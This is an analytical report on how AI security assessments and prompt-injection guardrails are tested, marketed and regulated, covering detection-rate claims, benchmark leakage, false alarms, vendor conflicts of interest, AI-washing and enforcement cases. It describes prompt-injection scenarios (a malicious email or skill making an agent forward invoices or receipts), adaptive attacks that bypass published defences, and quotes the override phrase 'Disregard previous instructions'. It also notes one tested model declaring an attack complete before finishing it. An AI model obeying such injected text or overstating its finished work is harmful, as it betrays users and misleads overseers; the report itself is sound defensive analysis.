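F5 sells something close to this. Its product AI Remediate builds guardrails "derived directly from validated attack prompts" (F5, 2026) and gives security teams before-and-after figures as evidence of improvement. F5 says on the product's page that it tests the new protections against the "original exploit paths" before the customer switches them on. According to Coder Legion's *F5 AI Remediate Closes the Gap* (2026), based on an interview with F5's vice president of AI, Jimmy White, a team of AI agents keeps trying candidate guardrails until one is 90% effective. If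 the agents measure effectiveness only on the original attacks, the winning guardrail's score will be too high, because they chose it for doing well on those attacks.

F5 also says it retests as models, prompts and AI behaviour change, so it may use more than the original attacks. Repeating the original attacks is still necessary, because a client whose assistant leaked invoices needs to know whether the email that caused the leak still works. But it is a mistake to present that check as an estimate of protection against attackers in general.

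The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep some test data from the people who build the filter. An assessor could give the engineers half of the successful attacks and save the rest for the retest. This helps less if both halves use the same few tricks in different words. It is safer to hold back whole types of attack or to have another firm write new attacks for the retest.

### Detection rates of 95% to 99%

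Guardrail vendors advertise a detection rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Check Point (2025), an Israeli security company, says the guardrails of Lakera, a start-up it was buying, detect more than 98% of attacks with under 0.5% false alarms. NeuralTrust claims 99.8% detection of indirect prompt injection with 0.6% false alarms, and 92% detection of jailbreaks with 2.3% false alarms.

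Check Point's announcement does not name the test behind its figures. NeuralTrust describes its jailbreak test, which used 21,600 prompts in nine languages, and reports that its model beat Amazon's guardrail by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's by 59. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* compares DKnownAI Guard with "three competing products" from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first, with 96.5% detection and 9.6% false alarms. Each comparison used its own set of attacks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer also can't use them to rank NeuralTrust against DKnownAI Guard or to check Lakera's 98%.

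Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* argues that such figures, which it puts at 95% to 98% or more, depend on tests that favour the vendor. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, including GuardBuster, a tool for testing guardrails, according to TechIntelPro's *Mindgard launches GuardBuster for AI guardrail testing*. It therefore competes with guardrail vendors for security budgets, and it profits when buyers distrust those vendors' figures.

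Mindgard describes three ways buyers test a guardrail and says the vendor influences all of them. The vendor may supply the test, often from public collections full of obvious attacks such as "Disregard previous instructions". The vendor may instead point to an independent benchmark, but vendors know the main benchmarks and have almost certainly made sure their products do well on them. Buyers may also write their own attacks, but those who lack the expertise tend to ask the vendor how. Mindgard calls the result "marking your own homework" and compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road.

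The mechanism is plausible, but Mindgard's evidence for it is weak. The company says several customers had found a large gap between advertised and actual detection, and that it has yet to see a guardrail its own adaptive tests cannot bypass. It names no products and gives no rates. A single bypass also shows little about how well a guardrail works, because even a filter that stops 99% of attacks would sometimes be bypassed.

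*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides better evidence, although Fomin also works for an AI security vendor, Zenity. Fomin used 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that recognise malicious prompts. The usual test used new examples from the datasets the classifier had trained on, while a stricter test used a dataset left out of training entirely. Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With one model, the AUC fell from 0.996 on the usual test to 0.912 on the stricter one, and across four models the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

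Fomin attributes this to classifiers partly learning to recognise the datasets. If every email from one collection is harmless and every role-playing prompt from another is an attack, a classifier can score well by telling emails from role-play. That shortcut fails on an email assistant, where the attacks also arrive as emails. A vendor could therefore keep its training and test examples strictly separate, report a 99% score in good faith, and still be wrong about the client's product.

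### Later tests of guardrails

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Schulhoff, got past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

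Tests published in 2026 have mostly used fixed attacks, which are easier to stop, but their results still vary widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 freely available detectors on the kind of text an agent reads. Liu, a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, replayed the tool calls of two simulated agents to collect outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks in some of them. To make the detectors comparable, Liu set each one's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs.

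A detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public benchmark of prompt injections in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, one of the simulated agents. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. None of the attacks in the 95.1% test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks and were placed in the same kinds of documents. This is another circular retest, but the usual check for overlap would miss it.

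Buyers had already received advice based on that benchmark. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks. According to Liu's summary, it concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. An outside tester with no conflict of interest can therefore repeat a vendor's error by choosing a benchmark that resembles the guardrail's training data.

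Liu's best detector, from Horizon-Labs, did much better. It caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on the other simulated agent, with almost no false alarms at its normal setting. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests, but its developers had trained it on text from agents. Schulhoff's flat statement that guardrails don't work is therefore too strong for fixed attacks. Liu warns that attackers who adapt to a detector would lower all these rates, and did not test closed commercial products.

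Other results from 2026 are worse, though the choice of benchmark explains part of the difference. The detectors in *From Detection to Decision* (2026) caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Most of those attacks came from BIPIA, where Liu also found that the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10.4%, compared with 69.4% on AgentDojo. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the filter LLM Guard caught 0.3% of attacks on one especially hard benchmark, even at a 5% false alarm rate.

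*Confidently Wrong* (2026) let attacks reach the target models to test whether the ones a guardrail misses would have failed anyway, as a vendor might argue. For two detectors in production use, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks worked, as did 37% to 46% of the caught ones. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of all the attacks that worked.

Independent figures for commercial guardrails are harder to find. The consultancy Wavestone tested three cloud products for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. It found that Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor blocked most of the weaknesses it had identified, even at their lowest settings, and that both did better than Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. Raising the sensitivity caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

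*AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), from the testing laboratory SecureIQLab, is a plan for testing AI security products independently. NSS Labs, another testing laboratory, has published a white paper on how to test guardrails. IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that the white paper had support from F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails.

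### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detection rate can mislead a buyer. Suppose an AI product receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its guardrail really does catch 98% of attacks with 1% false alarms:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,097 | 989,903 | 1,000,000 |

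Only 98 of the 10,097 alerts are real, or about one in a hundred. The false-alarm rate is low, but harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If the rate were halved to Check Point's 0.5%, still only about one alert in 50 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the guardrail could flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,000.

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, a long-standing problem in computer security. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes software that looks for malicious commands on ordinary computers. For the same reason, it produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected.

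Claims about accuracy are even less useful when attacks are this rare. The guardrail in the table classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

The effect of false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. If analysts have to read all 10,097 alerts, they will probably stop paying attention. If the product blocks flagged requests instead, 1% of harmless requests fail, which might be acceptable for a shop's chatbot. False alarms disrupt agents more because an agent reads many texts for each task. With 20 independent texts and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each, about 18% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one alarm. In Liu's test, a widely used detector from ProtectAI flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs at its default setting, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, flagged the harmless message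 "Password updated."

The false-alarm rate a vendor reports may also be lower than the rate the client will see in its own traffic. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a detector that had a nearly perfect F1 score (above 0.98) on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in a set on security-related topics. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure is not an estimate for normal use, but it may be close to what a company would see if its security staff used the assistant.

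A guardrail with 98% detection is still useful. In the example, it lets through two of the 100 attacks and reduces the requests that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000, which a slower and more careful check could handle. A larger share of its alerts are also real when attacks are more common. If one request in a hundred were an attack, about half the alerts would be real. But a blocked attacker can usually try again with different wording, so 98% detection per attempt does not mean that 98% of attackers fail.

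### Mergers of testing and protection

Since 2024, large companies have bought several of the best-known AI security start-ups. Kovacs reports in *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* that nine of the deals *SecurityWeek* had recorded in 2025 by early November were for AI security specialists. In most of these, a large firm was expanding its product range.

Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) gives a typical reason for such acquisitions. Buying Robust Intelligence would let Cisco build AI protection into the security and networking products its customers already had. Zscaler, a cloud security company, bought SPLX for its automated red teaming and its tools for finding and governing a company's AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025). OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's tests into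 Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents.

| Buyer | Company bought | Date | Testing and protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Completed September 24, 2024 | Start-up already had both | Cisco |
| Check Point | Lakera | Announced September 16, 2025 | Start-up already had both | Check Point |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Completed September 29, 2025 | F5 launched both the same day | F5 |
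| Zscaler | SPLX | Announced November 3, 2025 | Start-up already had both | Kovacs |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Announced March 9, 2026 | Testing tools join a model developer | OpenAI |

At least three of the five start-ups sold both tests and protection before they were acquired, so that conflict of interest predates the mergers. Robust Intelligence, for instance, had pioneered both automated red teaming and what Cisco calls the first "AI Firewall". The mergers gave these combined offerings larger sales forces and an existing customer base. They also left customers with fewer well-known testers that have no other product to sell.

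The Promptfoo deal raises a different concern, because OpenAI now controls a tool that many companies use to test applications built on its own models and its competitors' models. When Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, announced the sale in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they promised that the tool would stay open source and continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models".

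Open-source code gives outsiders a partial check. Anyone can read the tests, run them on OpenAI's models and a rival's, and publish the comparison. But outsiders can't see whether OpenAI puts less work into attacks that its own models handle badly. The promise also doesn't extend beyond the open-source tool to the version inside Frontier.

The other buyers, Cisco, Check Point and F5, all presented the combination of testing and protection as an advantage when they announced their deals, and none mentioned a conflict of interest. F5 stresses that its guardrails work with any model and are independent of any single model provider. That helps customers who want to switch models, but it doesn't affect whether F5's tests exaggerate the need for its guardrails.

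### The comparison with financial audit

American law restricts a similar combination in accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 forbids a firm that audits a listed company from also keeping that company's books, designing its financial information systems or taking over its internal audit, among other services. The auditor can still sell the client some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Section 203 requires the lead audit partner to step down after five years.

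A similar rule for AI security would let a firm sell both assessments and guardrails, but not to the same client. The case for it is strongest when the client passes the report to someone else. A customer who receives an assessment in answer to a security questionnaire is in much the same position as an investor reading audited accounts. Neither of them chose who did the work or can check it, and both may lose money if it was done badly.

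The comparison with financial audits is weaker when the client orders an assessment for its own use. Listed companies must have audits because investors depend on them, whereas an operator who wants to find holes in its own email assistant suffers most of the harm from a bad test and can hire someone else. The operator can also verify individual findings by repeating the attacks. A conflict of interest therefore gives it less reason to doubt a reproducible finding than to doubt a success rate or a statement that the assessor found nothing.

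The expected bias also differs. Congress worried that auditors would go easy on clients who bought consulting from them. A guardrail seller has an incentive to be harsh in the first test, before the client has bought anything. Like Enron's auditor, it has an incentive to go easy only at the retest, after the client has bought the guardrail.

Separating the two businesses would also achieve less in AI security than in accounting. Auditors work to detailed standards, and the Act created a board to inspect them. AI assessors have no agreed method, so a firm that sells no guardrails can still choose easy goals, a bad judge or a benchmark that one of the products was trained on. A ban on selling guardrails would also leave assessors dependent on their clients' fees, as the Act left auditors.

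### Replies from the combined firms

Firms that sell both services can reply that the people who build defences know the attacks best. Check Point says Lakera has collected more than 80 million attack patterns through its hacking game, Gandalf, and F5 says it adds over 10,000 patterns a month to its own database. Few independent testers could collect that many. This is a good reason to let such a firm run the first test but not the retest, because its guardrail will have been trained on the same collection.

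They can also reply that buyers want repairs, not just a list of problems. White told Coder Legion that F5's tool can produce a tested guardrail in under an hour for a complex problem that might otherwise take days. Red Hat's *F5 AI Guardrails quickstart answering hard questions*, written for a joint offering with F5, praises the "closed loop" in which test results feed into the guardrail's settings. Buyers have reason to pay for speed when attackers can already exploit a hole. Even an imperfect filter gives the client's engineers time to fix the underlying permissions, provided someone tells them about the problem.

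The third reply is that firms selling only tests have a financial interest in reporting problems. A tester who found nothing would struggle to sell the next report. Mindgard advises buyers to hire independent red teamers and to keep testing after the purchase, and it sells both services. Schulhoff tells companies to hire an expert or retrain their security staff, and he sells both advice and training.

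This reply is fair, but it is a better answer to the critics' anecdotes than to their main point. Liu has no guardrail or testing service to sell and still found that a detector's score on one benchmark was a weak predictor of its score on another. Mindgard itself calls guardrails a valuable layer of defence. A client can also keep most of the benefits of a combined firm by buying the test and the filter from it, then paying someone else to retest the filter with attacks its makers have not seen.

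## AI-washing: ordinary scanners sold as something more

A buyer who hires a tester with no guardrails to sell still has to find out what work the fee covers. The tester may be AI-washing, which SC Media's *What is ‘AI washing?’* defines as making deceptive or inaccurate claims about a company's use of AI that exploit the hype around the technology. The term is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating a company's environmental record.

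AI-washing by security firms can take two forms. A firm may misdescribe its tool, selling a conventional scanner that checks websites or servers for known faults as an "AI" or "agentic" penetration tester. Or it may misdescribe its work, agreeing to assess an AI product, such as the email assistant, but delivering only a conventional application scan or the unedited output of a free prompt scanner. The second form doesn't require the firm to claim that it uses AI itself.

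### What "AI pentesting" can mean

XBOW acknowledges in *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026) that "AI pentesting" has no agreed meaning. The company, which sells software that runs penetration tests autonomously, complains of "a fair amount of 'AI washing'" among vendors. It says "AI pentesting" can mean a language model wrapped around a scanner, machine learning that improves the detection of flaws, or agents that reason, adapt and chain exploits, using one flaw to reach the next. The term can also cover anything from scripted automation to fully autonomous exploitation.

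XBOW sorts the products into three categories. In AI-assisted testing, a person runs the test and the AI helps with individual tasks. In hybrid testing, a person directs the work and the AI runs whole phases of it. In autonomous testing, an agent explores and attacks the system from start to finish. XBOW's own product is autonomous, and the only drawback XBOW lists for that category is that it needs guardrails.

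These categories describe how much people do, not how much the AI contributes. A conventional scanner on a nightly timer also runs from start to finish without a person, so a vendor can truthfully call a product autonomous even if it contains almost no AI.

### The removal test

One way to find out what the AI contributes is to remove it and see which findings disappear. Suppose a scanner lists 40 possible flaws in an online shop, three of them real, and the vendor has added a language model to the scanner.

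If the model only writes the report, removing it leaves the same 40 findings in plainer prose. The buyer has paid for a scan.

If the model ranks the scanner's output, all 40 findings remain, but in a different order. The ranking may still be worth paying for, because a client with time to check only ten findings will be much better off if the three real ones are near the top. But the model has not found any vulnerabilities itself, so a seller who calls this a penetration test is overstating it.

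The third kind of model exploits flaws and verifies them. Say the scanner suspects that the shop's search box passes text to the database unchecked. An agent sends a crafted search, retrieves some customer records, finds an administrator's password among them and logs in. Without the agent, the buyer would still suspect the search box, but would have no proof and would not learn about the route to the administrator's account.

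The test should count only confirmed findings, since a model that invented 50 flaws would otherwise pass easily. In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, Sims distinguishes a lead, which is worth investigating, from a validated finding, which a tester has proved. Sims teaches penetration testing for SANS, which sells security courses. He adds that many AI systems scale up familiar techniques such as listing a site's pages, generating attack inputs and watching the responses. Using these techniques doesn't make the systems scanners, because human testers mostly use familiar techniques too.

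If a vendor does not let customers switch the model off, a buyer can run an ordinary scanner on the same system and compare the two reports.

### Whether AI agents do more than scan

Some critics think every AI penetration tester would fail such a test. In *Why AI Penetration Testing is Just Expensive Vulnerability Scanning*, Heffernan argues that automated tools can't understand how a business works or combine several small flaws into a serious attack. Heffernan is a sales leader at Edgescan, which sells a service it describes as 92% automation and 8% human validation. But he also says AI products offer automatic verification of exploits for known types of flaw, which is more than a scan does.

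The blanket claim is out of date because AI agents now find and exploit real flaws, including outside laboratories. For example, Cathedral's agents broke into Anthropic's internal systems in October 2026.

Experimental evidence also counts against Heffernan's point about combining flaws. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The server had three weak points: a practice web shop open to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a public file store that contained a list of passwords. Without any hint in the prompt, the small open model qwen2.5-coder took a password from the file store and tried it on the remote login in 57 of its 100 runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49.

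Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never reused a password in this way. The experiment can't show why, because the models differed in how much of the earlier conversation they could see and in how many steps they took.

The rest of the attack is less impressive under the removal test. The prompt told the models which standard hacking programs to use and which stages to follow, so a fixed script could probably also have found the three weak points. Reusing the password is the part a buyer would probably lose without the model.

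Heffernan's claim about business rules is better supported. In a survey by Pentest-Tools, which sells testing software, practitioners consistently named business logic as AI's biggest limitation. According to ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time*, one respondent said AI tools could identify SQL injection but struggled with rules such as a coupon that should work only once per customer.

### False findings

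In the same survey, nine in ten respondents who had used AI to generate findings said the results needed significant manual validation. One described a tool that produced 300 findings, of which 250 were junk, including duplicates and references to published vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Checking them took two days.

That anecdote is much worse than the typical answer. Just over six in ten respondents said that between 5% and 25% of AI findings needed significant validation, and 27% put the share above a quarter. Even so, checking the findings can be a lot of work. Only a fifth had a process that could handle 500 or more AI-generated candidates from one job, and 30% called that number unmanageable.

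ITPro doesn't give the sample size or explain how Pentest-Tools chose its respondents, so the percentages may not hold for testers in general. Pentest-Tools also sells products to people with this problem.

### Findings that change from run to run

An AI tester can also miss a flaw today that it would have found yesterday. In Erdem's experiment, the share of runs in which a model exploited all three services varied widely:

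| Model | Runs that exploited all three services |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 |
| qwen2.5-coder | 25 of 100 |

Claude's figure is misleadingly low because overload at Anthropic cut 39 of its runs short, and the other 61 all succeeded. The qwen model's failures would worry a buyer more. In 52 runs it declared the attack complete before it had exploited everything. It found the SQL injection in only 44 runs, so a buyer who ran it once would have had a 56% chance of missing that flaw. If the runs are independent, three in a row would all miss it about 18% of the time.

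These were cheap or older models even in March 2026, when Erdem ran them, and the target was easy, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the best commercial agents perform in late 2026. The advice to run a test more than once probably still applies, because language models continue to vary from run to run.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability in a different task, reading source code for flaws. All five researchers work for Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, and they used that scanner's 44 findings in ten small JavaScript projects as the reference. They had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models review each project five times with the same instructions.

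Of Claude's findings that Snyk's scanner had also reported, 134 of 158 appeared in all five runs. Claude's 161 additional findings were far less stable, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five. Stability varied greatly by configuration. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting produced five additional findings, all of which appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

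Tal and colleagues point out that the scanner's own score of 100% means only that it was consistent with itself. An additional finding from Claude could be a false alarm or a real flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only printed the text and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another, all 25 runs reported a probably real SQL injection that the scanner had missed.

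Repetition can't replace confirmation, since Claude repeated the false alarm as reliably as the real flaw. Removing Claude would eliminate both reports, but only the report of the real flaw would be a loss to the buyer. A buyer who uses the removal test on an AI tool should also run the tool several times, or they may credit it with a finding it would not make again.

Claude also missed flaws. In the largest project, its best configuration reported none of the path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Tal and colleagues recommend combining models with conventional scanners. That conclusion suits Snyk, but in these ten projects each approach found flaws the other missed.

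### Ordinary scans sold as AI assessments

The other form of AI-washing concerns the product under test. Suppose the operator of the email assistant orders an AI security assessment and the firm runs its usual web scanner. The scanner might find real faults, such as an outdated library or a badly configured login page, and attackers do exploit the software around models. But the scan doesn't test whether a malicious email can make the assistant forward invoices.

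An operator can end up with the same gap without any deception. Almost half the respondents in the Pentest-Tools survey said they test AI systems only when a stakeholder specifically requests it, so a company that orders a penetration test of "the application" may not get a test of the AI assistant inside it.

A firm that runs only a prompt scanner leaves the opposite gap. A common free scanner is garak, and Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain how it works and what it can't do in *garak*. Each of its probes sends prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as writing malware or repeating training data. Detectors then score the responses, and garak produces a web page that lists the most successful probes first. Users can group the results by OWASP's top ten risks for language models. A seller can therefore get a presentable report with familiar headings without writing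 anything.

garak's developers never claimed that such a document was an audit. They write that nobody can know the full set of vulnerabilities even for a single model, so garak "cannot offer comprehensive answers" about security, and that they designed it for use as part of a human assessment. It doesn't deal with problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls. For the email assistant, that excludes the mailbox permissions and the mail server's rules about outside addresses.

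The developers also warn that measuring the accuracy of garak's detectors may require people to label responses from each model. Other researchers later found large errors in those detectors. In 2024 the probes were only in English. The developers have changed garak since then, so its language coverage and detectors may have improved. Its limit in testing access controls is more basic, because garak tests a system by sending it text and reading the reply.

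Sellers of unedited scans also ignore a point made by Derczynski and colleagues, that a response counts as a failure only if it breaks a policy the operator has set for the product. They say that getting harmful text out of a model with no policy "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue". They also think it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently and a failure that matters in one product may not matter in another. Someone therefore has to check the results against the client's policy, and an unedited report shows that nobody did.

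A good assessor may well start with garak, and its developers recommend pairing it with other security tools, so using it isn't AI-washing in itself. The buyer can adapt the removal test by removing everything the free tool would have found. If nothing is left, the buyer has paid a specialist's fee for something almost free, since one research team spent less than $15 running garak against three models. Nobody has counted how many commercial assessments would fail this test. The critics rely mostly on experience, as when the former Giskard developer admitted that the company's tools made it easy to run superficial exercises.

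### Disagreement among scanners for agent add-ons

Even a scanner built for AI products may examine only part of the risk. Agents increasingly use add-ons called skills, which are files of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. A skill might contain instructions for the email assistant to file expense claims, and a malicious version could also include an instruction to send a copy of every receipt to a stranger.

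ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, displays verdicts from three scanners. One uses a language model, one searches code and text for suspicious patterns (static analysis), and the third, VirusTotal, combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three scanners' verdicts on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446 (1.8%) of those. The language-model scanner alone accounted for 15,874.

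Two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, because disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malware.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flagged skills that it caught | Share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
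|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. Xiong and Zhang drew their sample from 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive, so the rates may be different for the whole registry.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same pattern in 67,453 skills. Only 0.69% of them were flagged by all three scanners, which the researchers say is because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware in the attached files, while SkillSpector looks for dangerous instructions and excessive permissions. Four of the six researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and the other two work for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

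The registry's own verdicts fit this account, but they aren't independent evidence that any scanner was right, because they came from an automated review by a language model that had already seen the scanners' results. Of 206 skills the registry judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of 25,504 it judged only suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged about three quarters.

Koc and colleagues, who make or deploy scanners, deny that the disagreement reflects deficiencies in them. They are probably right that different scanners suit different risks, but the human review in the other study suggests that each scanner also misses a good deal. An assessor who runs an antivirus scan over an agent's skills and calls it an AI security assessment has checked the attached files but largely ignored the instructions, which distinguish skills from ordinary software.

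### Legal action over false AI claims

Two US agencies have acted against companies for false claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues firms that deceive customers, including business customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues those that deceive investors. The law firm DLA Piper's alert *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC AI-washing cases from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

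The closest parallel to a relabelled scanner comes from advertising. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold small businesses an "AI-powered" service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC (2026) finalized the orders on August 27.

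The FTC brought a second charge against the two smaller firms for supplying Cox with misleading sales material. A company that licenses a scanner to consultancies and gives them brochures that advertise it as an agentic penetration test could conceivably face a similar charge.

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and outperform metal detectors. In 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity in response, which led to a 50% false-alarm rate. The proposed settlement of November 2024 prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its test results or its use of AI, and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Commissioner Holyoak supported the complaint but objected to the cancellations (*Holyoak Concurring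 Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv*, 2024). The FTC's case page, *Evolv Technologies*, still lists the case as pending.

Workado advertised a tool that detected AI-written text with "98 percent" accuracy. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's complaint, which alleged that Workado had trained the tool only for academic writing. The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to August 28, 2025, bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such tools without reliable evidence. The order is relevant to guardrail vendors that advertise detection rates of 98% or 99%.

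The SEC's cases and a related criminal prosecution have led to penalties ranging from modest fines to prison. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), from a law firm that defends companies in such investigations, describes the main cases. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 in 2024 over claims about AI they did not have, without admitting wrongdoing. The former head of Kubient, which sold AI software to detect advertising fraud, pleaded guilty in the related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

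The founder of the shopping app Nate has pleaded not guilty to fraud. Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app's AI completed purchases on its own, when contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. As of June 2026, his case was the first of this kind headed to trial. The equivalent in security would be an "autonomous" tester whose work is secretly done by people, who might test better than the AI the customers ordered.

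There is no known FTC or SEC case against a seller of AI security assessments. The closest from 2026 is the SEC's February action against the software company C-Hear. The SEC alleges in *C-Hear, Inc.; Adena Harmon* that the company falsely told investors the federal government had tried and failed to hack one of its products. The alleged lie was about the result of a security test, but C-Hear was not selling tests.

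Existing cases suggest that sellers are most exposed when they advertise a specific detection rate without evidence, which puts them in much the same position as Workado, or when they promise an agent and deliver a scan, which resembles the Cox case. A firm that calls its scanner "AI-powered" because a model writes the summary would be harder to pursue, since the description is literally true.

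## How buyers and practitioners judge an assessment

Regulators can pursue a seller who lies about a product, but a buyer who receives a truthful but mediocre report has to notice the problem alone. This is difficult because assessors can list only the flaws they found. If an assessor reports three flaws in an email assistant, the buyer doesn't learn how many others the assessor missed.

A security assessment resembles what economists call a credence good, one that buyers can't easily evaluate even after using it. A company that buys bad accounting software, by contrast, usually finds out within weeks. If nobody breaks into the tested assistant during the next year, the assessor may have done good work, or attackers may never have tried. If someone does break in, they may have used a flaw that the developers introduced after the test.

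Few people have a reason to question a report without findings. The operator can launch on schedule, the customer who asked for a test can mark the request complete, and the assessor avoids an argument with the client. An alarming report at least gives the client's engineers findings to check.

### The economics of hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies the idea to security products, using the example of a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. If the same theory holds for AI security assessments, a firm that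 spends two weeks testing by hand will struggle to charge for that work when a competitor can produce a similar-looking document after an afternoon with a scanner, and careful firms will have to cut corners or leave the market.

The market doesn't look like that extreme case yet. Spending is growing, and the two British suppliers with public day rates charge more for AI work than for conventional testing. But a day rate doesn't show how much a tester gets done in a day, so quality could fall without prices falling.

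Anderson adds that the problem gets worse when the people who choose an evaluator aren't the ones who suffer from a bad evaluation. Under a European scheme for certifying security products, vendors hired their own evaluators, which gave them a reason to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions. A company that needs a report to satisfy a customer's questionnaire has the same incentive.

Buyers who can't observe quality choose by other criteria. Schneier (2007) recalls in *A Security Market for Lemons* that, of the more than a hundred firewalls competing in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the winners were easy to set up and didn't annoy users, but weren't the most secure. Reviewers compared what they could easily measure, such as the number of data packets a firewall handled per second or the number of known attacks in an intrusion detector's database. The number of prompts in an AI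 scanner's library is similarly easy to compare, but it is a poor guide to whether the scanner would detect the theft of an invoice.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, disputes the assumption that sellers of security know how good their products are. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps but not that it will stop a burglar. The manufacturer can't easily check this either, because burglars look for weaknesses the manufacturer didn't test for. Grigg predicts that when neither buyers nor sellers know what works, both will adopt the same "best practices" as everyone else, more to avoid costs that others might impose on them than to improve security. Anderson similarly observes that managers often buy from big-name suppliers because that is least likely to get them fired.

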